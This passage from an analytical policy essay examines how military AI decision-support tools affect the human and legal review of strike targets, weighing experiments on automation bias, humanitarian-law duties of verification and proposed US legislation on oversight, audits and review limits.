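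Training can make individual reviewers more sceptical, but a sceptical reviewer ordered to check only whether the target is a man will do little better than a trusting one.

### Cadets identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues measured whether people followed wrong advice, which approval rates can't show. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets taking a compulsory international relations course at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. Everyone in the public sample was 25 or younger and had attended university.

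Participants classified pictures of aircraft as friendly or enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They completed five practice rounds and then ten real ones, with a limit of ten or seven seconds. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their first answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and made some of the advice wrong.

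When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and performance during practice. Cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5 percent of cases) than when it wasn't (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference to them.

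The cadets may simply have been better at the task. In practice they identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 percent, barely better than guessing between two answers. People who know they are guessing have good reason to take advice. The researchers still find a difference when their model includes practice scores, but they can't separate the effect of military training from other differences between West Point cadets in 2025 and young civilians in 2022. For instance, the cadets knew more about AI. Kahn and Horowitz had earlier found that over-reliance was most common among people with a little knowledge of AI and levelled off among those with more.

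Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, at about 44 percent for the cadets and 45 percent for the public. This result looks doubtful. They say they analyzed only cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 236 cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and AI gave the advice in 44 percent of all rounds, which suggests about 520 easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include almost all of them, even those without disagreement. If so, a cadet who was already right and received correct advice would count as averse to algorithms for keeping the same answer. The true rate of rejecting useful corrections could be much lower.

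This problem affects the estimates for wrong advice less, and they give the claim modest support because they suggest that people with military training can resist a machine's errors. But the design tested only errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. It couldn't show whether cadets would notice a danger the system had failed to mention, as a reviewer would need to do if a clinic were missing from the no-strike list.

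### Cadets with a gun sight

Dobos and colleagues tested a task closer to a decision to use force. They filmed actors in short scenes and showed the clips to 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, who played gunners protecting a patrol. In one scene, a stranger came out of a cabin with either a rifle or a camera. In another, a man or woman walked past holding a gun or a phone. Each trainee watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds and could click a mouse to shoot, under orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

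Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were false. Neither the true nor the false labels made a detectable difference to the decisions. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees trusted their own eyes enough to give the labels no significant weight. With 81 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and the researchers warn against assuming that the same would happen in battle.

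These gunners can see that the object is a camera regardless of its label, but a lawyer reading a target file has often seen neither the warehouse nor the people in it, and much of the file's information about them may have come through the software. The result suggests that reviewers judge more independently when they can look at the underlying evidence themselves, so a headquarters might benefit more if reviewers spent an extra hour watching the original video than rereading a summary.

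### What extra time changes

None of these military experiments isolates the effect of time. In the aircraft test, the time limit varied with how much of the aircraft was visible, so the effect of three more seconds cannot be separated from the effect of visibility. The best evidence on time comes from studies of non-experts, three of which Mastrianni and colleagues summarise.

In the study closest to reviewing a machine-prepared file, Rastogi and colleagues showed participants an AI prediction at the start of each task. People with more time were more likely to move far enough away from a wrong prediction. Cao and colleagues asked participants for their own answers before showing them the AI's recommendation, and more time made participants more likely to abandon their first answer and accept the AI's. In both studies, people with less time were more likely to stick with the first answer,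 whether it was the AI's or their own.

This supports the fourth step of the claim. A target file usually begins with the machine's suggestion, and extra time helped people escape an error when they started from one. But the tasks were much easier to check than a target. Rastogi's participants predicted how students would perform, and nobody had hidden most of the evidence from them.

A headquarters could also ask reviewers to record a provisional view before they see the AI's recommendation. Studies outside the military suggest that this makes people less likely to accept AI recommendations, whether correct or wrong. It also takes time, so it is a plausible use for hours that software has saved. When time is short, showing the recommendation first may be better. Swaroop and colleagues found that under time pressure, people who saw the AI's recommendation first answered faster than those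 who saw it later, and about as accurately.

Mastrianni and colleagues tested experts under time pressure in a field where mistakes can also kill. Thirty-five clinicians from six American health systems judged whether injured patients in twelve simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They decided correctly more often with a display that organised the patient's information and recommended a treatment than with no AI support, even though some recommendations were wrong. A display that only organised the information brought no significant improvement over no support, but the two displays did not differ significantly from each other either. Neither display made the clinicians slower.

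The study also describes a trade-off between accuracy and time that applies to the truck with the rocket launcher. An early recommendation rests on little information, while a late one may come after people have made up their minds. If software classifies the truck in the third minute from one blurred image, the crew has seventeen minutes left but may stick with a bad guess. If the software waits until the twelfth minute, its guess should be better, but the crew has eight minutes left to question it.

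Reviewers may also leave extra time unused. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment and found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. But the same people put in less effort when the AI was confident. A reviewer might therefore be reluctant to accept a machine's answer and still not investigate it, which is another reason not to treat reluctance to approve as evidence of close review.

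Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the best policy in their setting is to automate the cases where the AI is confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. This policy resembles the hope of saving expert attention for hard targets. But it works only if the AI is mostly right when it is confident and its remaining errors are tolerable. A system that sent people only the doubtful targets might well have let through the school in Minab, which the main American database still listed as a military site.

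### Who took part

| Study | Participants | Decision | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Whether to approve a simulated strike | Less willing to act on AI than on human intelligence |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 American cadets and 702 young civilians | Whose aircraft is it? | Cadets followed wrong AI advice less often |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Whether to shoot a person on video | AI labels made no detectable difference |
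| Mastrianni and colleagues | 35 clinicians | Whether to order urgent treatment | Better decisions with information and a recommendation |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Participants in an online experiment | Whether a statement is true | Too little weight on AI, but less effort when it was confident |

None of these studies describes its participants as serving military lawyers. The Israeli sample is the most relevant because participants worked with a copy of a real system, but approving a simulated strike is different from advising a commander about one. Cadets have little or no experience of reviewing targets. The findings from civilians and clinicians can suggest how people respond to advice and deadlines, but the percentages don't apply to a targeting cell.

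The experiments also don't reproduce a wartime caseload. The cadets, trainee officers and clinicians each worked through a fixed set of ten or twelve cases. A reviewer in a large campaign may see dozens a day for weeks, with colleagues waiting and superiors asking for more. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* predicts that judgement becomes procedural when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. This is plausible, but experiments with so few cases can't test it.

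A direct test would give military lawyers a day's worth of invented files, some assembled by hand and some by software, with errors planted in both. Some lawyers would have half an hour per file and others two hours, and the number of files would be either five or twenty-five. The planted errors should include evidence that looks independent but comes from the same source, and a missing piece of contrary evidence, because lawyers are least likely to catch these by reading for longer.

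### When reviewers have the facts and still disagree

Such a test works for factual errors, where the researchers know the right answer. Proportionality judgments are harder to score. Daniel Statman, a philosopher at the University of Haifa, told the Israel Democracy Institute that the difficult cases arise when an army foresees that attacking a legitimate target will cause civilian casualties.

For *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues gave such decisions to legal and moral experts in 11 countries, military officers in two, and laypeople. The researchers assessed whether the experts agreed with one another, whether people's judgements responded to the factors that ought to matter, and how well people resisted bias. The experts and officers responded well to those factors, unlike the laypeople. The experts did not agree closely with one another, which is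 the unreliability the title refers to.

The good result on relevant factors supports the claim in one respect, because if trained reviewers respond to facts, better facts should improve their decisions. A lawyer who learns that an attack on the warehouse would probably harm 23 people in the school, rather than one, is likely to give different advice. In this case, the improvement comes from the facts that the extra time uncovers. The result also means that experiments with the public are a poor guide to how professionals weigh a strike.

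The disagreement limits what more time can do. Two competent lawyers may each spend two hours on the same complete file and still differ because one gives the rockets more weight than the other. A third hour might settle a dispute about how many people sleep in the school, but it is less likely to settle how many of their deaths destroying the rockets would justify. Even when people prepared files entirely by hand, the advice a commander received could depend on which lawyer was on duty.

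The headquarters could respond by giving two lawyers one hour each instead of giving one lawyer both hours. If 40 percent of qualified lawyers would object to a particular strike, a single reviewer has a 40 percent chance of objecting. If two lawyers review the file separately, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.6², or 64 percent. The commander would then hear about the disagreement more often and could ask about the reasons for it before deciding.

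Second opinions also produce more objections to strikes that nearly all lawyers would accept. If 10 percent of lawyers would object to a strike, using two reviewers instead of one raises the chance of an objection from 10 to 19 percent. The lawyers also have to form their views separately, and from the underlying evidence where possible. If both start from the same machine-written summary, they may make the same mistake, and their agreement would be little better evidence than one lawyer's opinion.

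## Whether the law requires saved capacity to be spent on verification

Second opinions, longer reviews and searches for contrary evidence take time that a commander could use for something else. A headquarters that saves time with software may choose to spend it on review, but it is less clear that the law requires it to. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and the word "feasible" can support either position.

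### When a check becomes cheap

The argument for a duty is that what is feasible for a force depends on its means. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, quotes the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal's prosecutor. The committee said commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence on potential targets and must direct their forces "to use available technical means to properly identify targets". On this view, a force that acquires a better way of checking targets must use it.

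Under Wolf's test, a precaution is feasible if its humanitarian benefit, mainly the civilians it would save from death or injury, outweighs its military burden. If software reduces the burden of a check and the benefit stays the same, some checks that were not feasible will become feasible.

One such check is a search of old records for anything that contradicts the description of a target, like the remarks an American analyst made in 2019 about the school in Minab. Suppose this takes four hours per file by hand. Checking 1,000 files would take 4,000 hours, and a commander could plausibly call that impracticable. Once a program can do the search overnight, the commander can no longer plausibly say so. Staff still have to resolve whatever the program flags, but if it flags 200 files and each takes an hour, they need 200 hours, a twentieth of the original time.

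Dorsey's *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* adds that attackers must fully meet the duties of constant care and precaution before and during the proportionality assessment. If so, a headquarters cannot make up for a skipped check by estimating casualties more precisely.

### What counts as a military cost

The same test lets a commander refuse some checks. Under most rules of humanitarian law, expense does not excuse a violation. A state cannot argue, for example, that it deliberately bombed civilian buildings because sparing them would have been too expensive. Wolf reads the duty to verify differently, because "feasible" takes into account military considerations such as delay, danger to the attacker's own troops and a lower chance of hitting the target. Wolf also counts lost output, since the same number of operators will process fewer targets if they spend longer on each.

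Humanitarian law does not limit the number of lawful attacks or set a minimum time for review. A commander who uses the hours saved to attack fifty lawful targets instead of ten does not break the law merely by attacking more.

Software that speeds up target development can even weaken the legal case for checking by hand. In the hypothetical headquarters with ten analysts, the fusion tool cut the work on a target from ten analyst-hours to two. An hour of extra verification used to take the time needed to develop a tenth of a new target, and now takes the time needed to develop half of one. Making checks easier reduces the military disadvantage of verification, but freeing analysts' time may leave that disadvantage unchanged or increase it, at least until the force runs short of targets worth attacking.

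A supporter of the duty can reply that it applies to each attack a commander decides to make, and that nobody has to attack the eleventh target. A commander who has no time to check ten files because the staff are preparing forty more has created the shortage of time. It would be strange if setting a higher quota lowered the standard of care. Wolf does not settle how much weight lost targets should get, and says only that the weighing need not follow the standard used for proportionality.

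The reply seems stronger for extra attacks that could wait and weaker for attacks that would stop an enemy from firing. In either case, the law requires a minimum level of checking. Wolf accepts cost as a reason to skip a precaution only if the attack would meet the minimum standards of distinction without that precaution.

### One spare hour

Suppose an analyst has a free hour this evening and can either recheck a rocket warehouse that aircraft will attack tomorrow or finish the file on a second target.

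If there is a 10 percent chance that the warehouse is really a bakery where the attack would kill ten bakers, an hour's recheck that catches such a mistake half the time saves 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 lives on average. If earlier checks have reduced the chance of a mistake to 1 percent, the recheck saves 0.05 lives on average.

If the second target is a fuel depot that will still be there next week, the recheck delays that attack slightly and has few other drawbacks. The recheck looks feasible at 0.5 lives and probably at 0.05 as well. Under Wolf's test, the analyst should recheck the warehouse.

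If the second target is a launcher that will fire on a city tonight, the commander has a strong military reason to spend the hour finishing its file. But the commander can also postpone the attack on the warehouse until someone has time to check it. The launcher's urgency justifies leaving the warehouse unchecked tonight, but bombing it unchecked tomorrow would need a further reason, such as the rockets being moved at dawn.

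The second file also needs verification. If the analyst spends the whole hour preparing it, someone else must check it, so the headquarters has used up its spare capacity and added to its reviewers' work.

Whether the law requires this depends heavily on how often the files are wrong. Wolf compares a system that is wrong about two in ten of the targets it proposes with one that is wrong about one in 100. Halving the errors would remove 100 mistakes per 1,000 proposals from the first system and five from the second. A precaution that justifies its military disadvantages in the first case may not in the second, and a commander who has never measured the error rate cannot tell which case applies.

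### What the duty requires of the software

Legal writing on precautions has mostly focused on the operator, such as how much time they have and whether they trust the machine too much. Wolf argues that the duty to take precautions also covers the system, because careful work at one stage is worth little if a later stage undoes it. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for another building. Legal review of the intended target, however careful, could not protect the embassy.

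On this reading, measuring the system's error rate is a precaution. A force must also decide whether to use the software for a given task. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. A commander with those results would have had reason to leave the task to people, especially in snow, unless the delay caused a serious military disadvantage. Wolf does not assume that software will always be worse, and the same reasoning would favour using it if tests showed it was more accurate.

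Another choice is what evidence the system relies on. Programs often cannot detect the fact that makes someone a lawful target, such as membership of an armed group, so they use signs that tend to go with it, which Wolf calls proxy features. A uniform is a strong proxy. Frequent phone changes are weak evidence alone, but may be more informative in combination with other signs.

The required score also matters. In one of Wolf's examples, 99 percent of the people who show every sign are members of the group, but only half the members show every sign. The strict setting below applies these figures to a group of 1,000. The looser setting and the 1,000 reviewer-hours are invented.

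| | Strict setting | Looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 500 | 800 |
| Other people flagged | 5 | 200 |
| Files to review | 505 | 1,000 |
| Review time per file | 1 hour 59 minutes | 1 hour |

The looser setting finds 300 more members and wrongly flags 195 more people. It also halves the time available to find those mistakes. Whoever chooses the setting therefore affects how closely each target can be reviewed, even before the review begins. The commander may lawfully consider the members a strict setting would miss, but has to weigh them against the people a loose one would wrongly flag.

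Wolf then divides the human check into two kinds. An operator can look at some of the data the system used and judge whether the result seems plausible, or apply a test the system has not used. The reported check that Lavender's targets were men was of the second kind, but an additional test may still be a poor one. If 195 of the 200 wrongly flagged people are men, this check catches only five of the mistakes.

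The software that locates a target also needs testing. +972 Magazine reported that a program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted Israeli operators when a person on the target list had reached home. Wolf uses the magazine's account as an illustration and does not vouch for it. If 90 percent of the names on a list are correct, the program locates people correctly 90 percent of the time, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, only 81 percent of alerts will lead to a real member at the right address.

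Staff can change a score in an afternoon, but other choices are hard to reverse during a war. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on military AI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a force has fielded a system, and recommends certification before the government awards a contract. Senator Elissa Slotkin's proposed AI Guardrails Act has a more specific test, which would let the defense secretary waive the bill's ban on autonomous killing only if, among other conditions, the system made no more errors than trained people. That test would not cover a tool that only suggests targets, but the same comparison would be useful there.

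Testing may therefore be one of the best uses of saved hours. Discovering that the software misclassifies bakeries as rocket stores helps reviewers with every later file of that kind, whereas an hour spent on one file helps with only that target. Testing does not replace the check on an individual target.

### When capacity was the limit

Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany are concerned with the number of lawful attacks, which limited capacity used to keep well below the legal maximum. In Shereshevsky's example, people might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system might identify 50 in a day. At that rate, the system would identify 18,250 in a year.

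Shereshevsky and Shany argue that this extra capacity threatens a principle of restraint that underlies the law, because armies can come much closer to the legal maximum and cause far more destruction without breaking any rule. Shereshevsky describes the argument as theoretical rather than empirical.

If they are right, it may help explain why the law has no minimum review time. When staff needed days to compile a file by hand, somebody had to look at the target for days. The drafters of a 1977 treaty had little reason to worry that an army might approve a target within seconds of first hearing about it. This is only a guess about the law's history, but it shows how a rule that worked tolerably when staff compiled files by hand could offer less protection once software speeds up the work.

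Shereshevsky and Shany propose a stricter version of proportionality for strikes that use these systems. One form is the restriction to high-value targets described earlier. Another would presume a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. If the threshold were five casualties, the daytime attack beside the school, with an estimated 30, would be presumed illegal. Under the old American cutoff, the same estimate only meant that a more senior official had to make the decision.

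Shereshevsky acknowledges that high-value targets are hard to define and that defenders might hide among civilians. Under a fixed threshold, a commander who knows the number is five could protect a launcher by keeping six civilians beside it. The threshold is also only as reliable as the casualty estimate. An army could avoid either form of the rule by claiming that an analyst had found the target without AI support.

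Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) warns that routine use of AI in targeting can make civilian harm seem normal. Short reviews could become normal in the same way. If every headquarters approves files in minutes, an hour-long review may start to look like more than the law requires, even where it is practicable.

### Limits on volume and minimum checks

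The most direct way to use the saved time for closer review is to tie the number of targets to the number of reviewers. A force might limit each legal adviser to five planned targets a day, the workload in the hypothetical headquarters before it bought any software. Analysts could then work faster without shortening the legal review of each target.

Congress has not taken up the idea of requiring saved capacity to be spent on verification. Just Security examined the military AI bills before the Senate and found that none dealt with the pace and scale of operations or specified how much time an operator needs. It urges legislators to consider how to include safeguards in fast campaigns, but does not propose a ratio. It notes that the American military tends to resist limits on pace.

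The burden would be heaviest at the start of a war. In a sworn declaration in June 2026, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that Maven workflows, with help from the chatbot Grok, had supported attacks on 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. At five targets per lawyer per day, that pace would require 100 lawyers, or fewer if they had reviewed fixed sites before the war. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objects more generally that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency is unlikely to suit a war with a competitor such as China. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm states that its approach can be scaled to such a war.

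A commander could get around the ratio by putting several launchers in one file, counting junior officers as reviewers after a short course, or treating planned strikes as dynamic. The rule would need a common definition of a file and a separate limit for fleeting targets.

Minimum checks are less restrictive. They could require every file to show the date of the latest imagery, the origin of each source and the result of a search for protected sites. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* calls for allied governments to agree, before they fully integrate the systems, on which judgements must remain human. It also calls for the technology that speeds up targeting to be used to strengthen oversight. Minimum checks would be a natural place to start because software can do part of the work.

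Several American proposals would require more human judgement where the risk is higher. Section 1647 of the Senate's draft of the annual defence policy bill would sort systems into two tiers, each with its own required level of judgement. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would send uncertain or anomalous outputs for extra human review, which would direct attention to doubtful cases without taking much time. But a military could set the software to rarely report uncertainty, or place a system in the lower tier. Reviewing only uncertain or anomalous outputs would also miss mistakes presented with confidence, like the one in the Minab file.

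A minimum review time is easier to define than a minimum check, but it is also easier to fake, because a reviewer can leave a file open for fifteen minutes while reading something else. For the truck with the rocket launcher, fifteen minutes might also take up most of the time available to strike. The rule would therefore need an exception for urgent attacks, which would give commanders an incentive to call more attacks urgent.

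### A second source

Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs, members of the House of Representatives, introduced a bill in July that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The requirement would last five years from enactment and would exempt missile defence.

Such a rule could help a great deal. In the earlier warehouse example, a second independent report raised the probability that the warehouse held rockets from 50 to 80 percent. If a recent drone flight showed flour deliveries instead, the reviewer would have a reason to reject the target.

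But a source that doesn't use AI may still not be independent. An informant may repeat a rumour that is already in the software's data, or an analyst may confirm a suggestion after reading only the software's summary. A rule that covers "AI-generated" targets is also easy to evade, because an analyst could retype a suggestion into a new file and claim to have developed the target. A better rule would require staff to record where each piece of evidence originated and to have at least one piece that the system had not used.

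A verification requirement would take up surveillance time. Spending two drone-hours on each of 500 targets a day would take 1,000 drone-hours, or about 42 drones in the air around the clock. An army would also miss some real targets that have only one source, especially those that appear briefly. It may relax the requirement when it matters most, as the IDF reportedly did with Lavender when the war in Gaza began. A statute would be harder to relax than an internal order.

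### Logs and audits

Keeping records of review time and rejections would leave commanders free to set their own pace and let others see how they had used that freedom. Software can record when a reviewer opens a file, which evidence they look at and whether they reject the target, and this takes almost no staff time.

Gillibrand's pending bill would require documentation and audit mechanisms for AI applications with serious consequences, and Senator Mark Kelly's would make the military keep records of targeting decisions. According to Just Security, the proposals give little guidance on what the records must contain. None of the provisions it describes specifically requires a log of review time.

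Logs become less reliable once superiors judge people by them. If a headquarters wants to show that one target in ten fails review, analysts can add weak files for the lawyers to reject. A long review time may also reflect a slow computer, and a short one may reflect an easy case. An auditor would therefore need to read a random sample of files alongside the figures. The military also has a legitimate reason to keep detailed logs secret, because an enemy could learn from them which signs lead to an attack. Inspectors with clearances could still examine the logs.

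Investigators audit strikes to check whether the review reached the right answer. At the congressional hearing in September 2026, the ethicist and former officer Joseph Chapa urged policymakers to consider whether they can audit an AI system's decisions afterwards. He warned that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system produced a recommendation, as Oliverio reports. A force therefore has to save the inputs, software version and settings from the time of the strike, because investigators who rerun a newer version on updated data may get a different answer.

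Foreign Policy in Focus proposes a "civilian stop rule", under which credible evidence of grave civilian harm would temporarily suspend the system in comparable missions. Commanders would have a reason to check targets beforehand, since they could lose the tool after one bad strike. But an enemy would also have a reason to invent or exaggerate casualties, and a suspension mid-campaign could force staff back to slower methods that might not be safer. The military could also define "comparable missions" narrowly, or avoid finding credible evidence by investigating very little.

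American capacity for such audits has shrunk along with the civilian-harm teams. In May 2026 the Defense Department's inspector general found that funding for the programme's data platform had also ended and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Federal law still requires the Pentagon to operate its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. A duty to audit would likewise need funding and staff protected by law.

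### What was in force in 2026

SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that governments have spent longer discussing autonomous weapons than decision-support systems. American rules have the same emphasis. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on human judgement covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not all the software that helps to choose a target. According to Lyngaas, the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the targeting process they may use AI.

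The House version of the defence policy bill would extend the directive to systems that recommend or materially influence decisions to use force. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that covering mission planning would be a "big change". The extension would add requirements on auditing, testing and human intervention. These could lead to closer review if the Pentagon took review time into account when writing them.

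These were still proposals that summer. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, but a vote in the Senate to begin debate on its own version had failed eight days earlier. The two chambers still had to agree on a single text and send it to the president.

Congress can also press for information without passing a new rule, for example by asking defence officials the questions that Hathaway and colleagues published in November. To find out whether saved time is spent on legal review, members would need figures from particular days of the Iran war, including how many files each legal adviser handled, how long they spent on them and how many targets they advised against striking. Officials could supply these figures in a classified session if publishing them would help an enemy.
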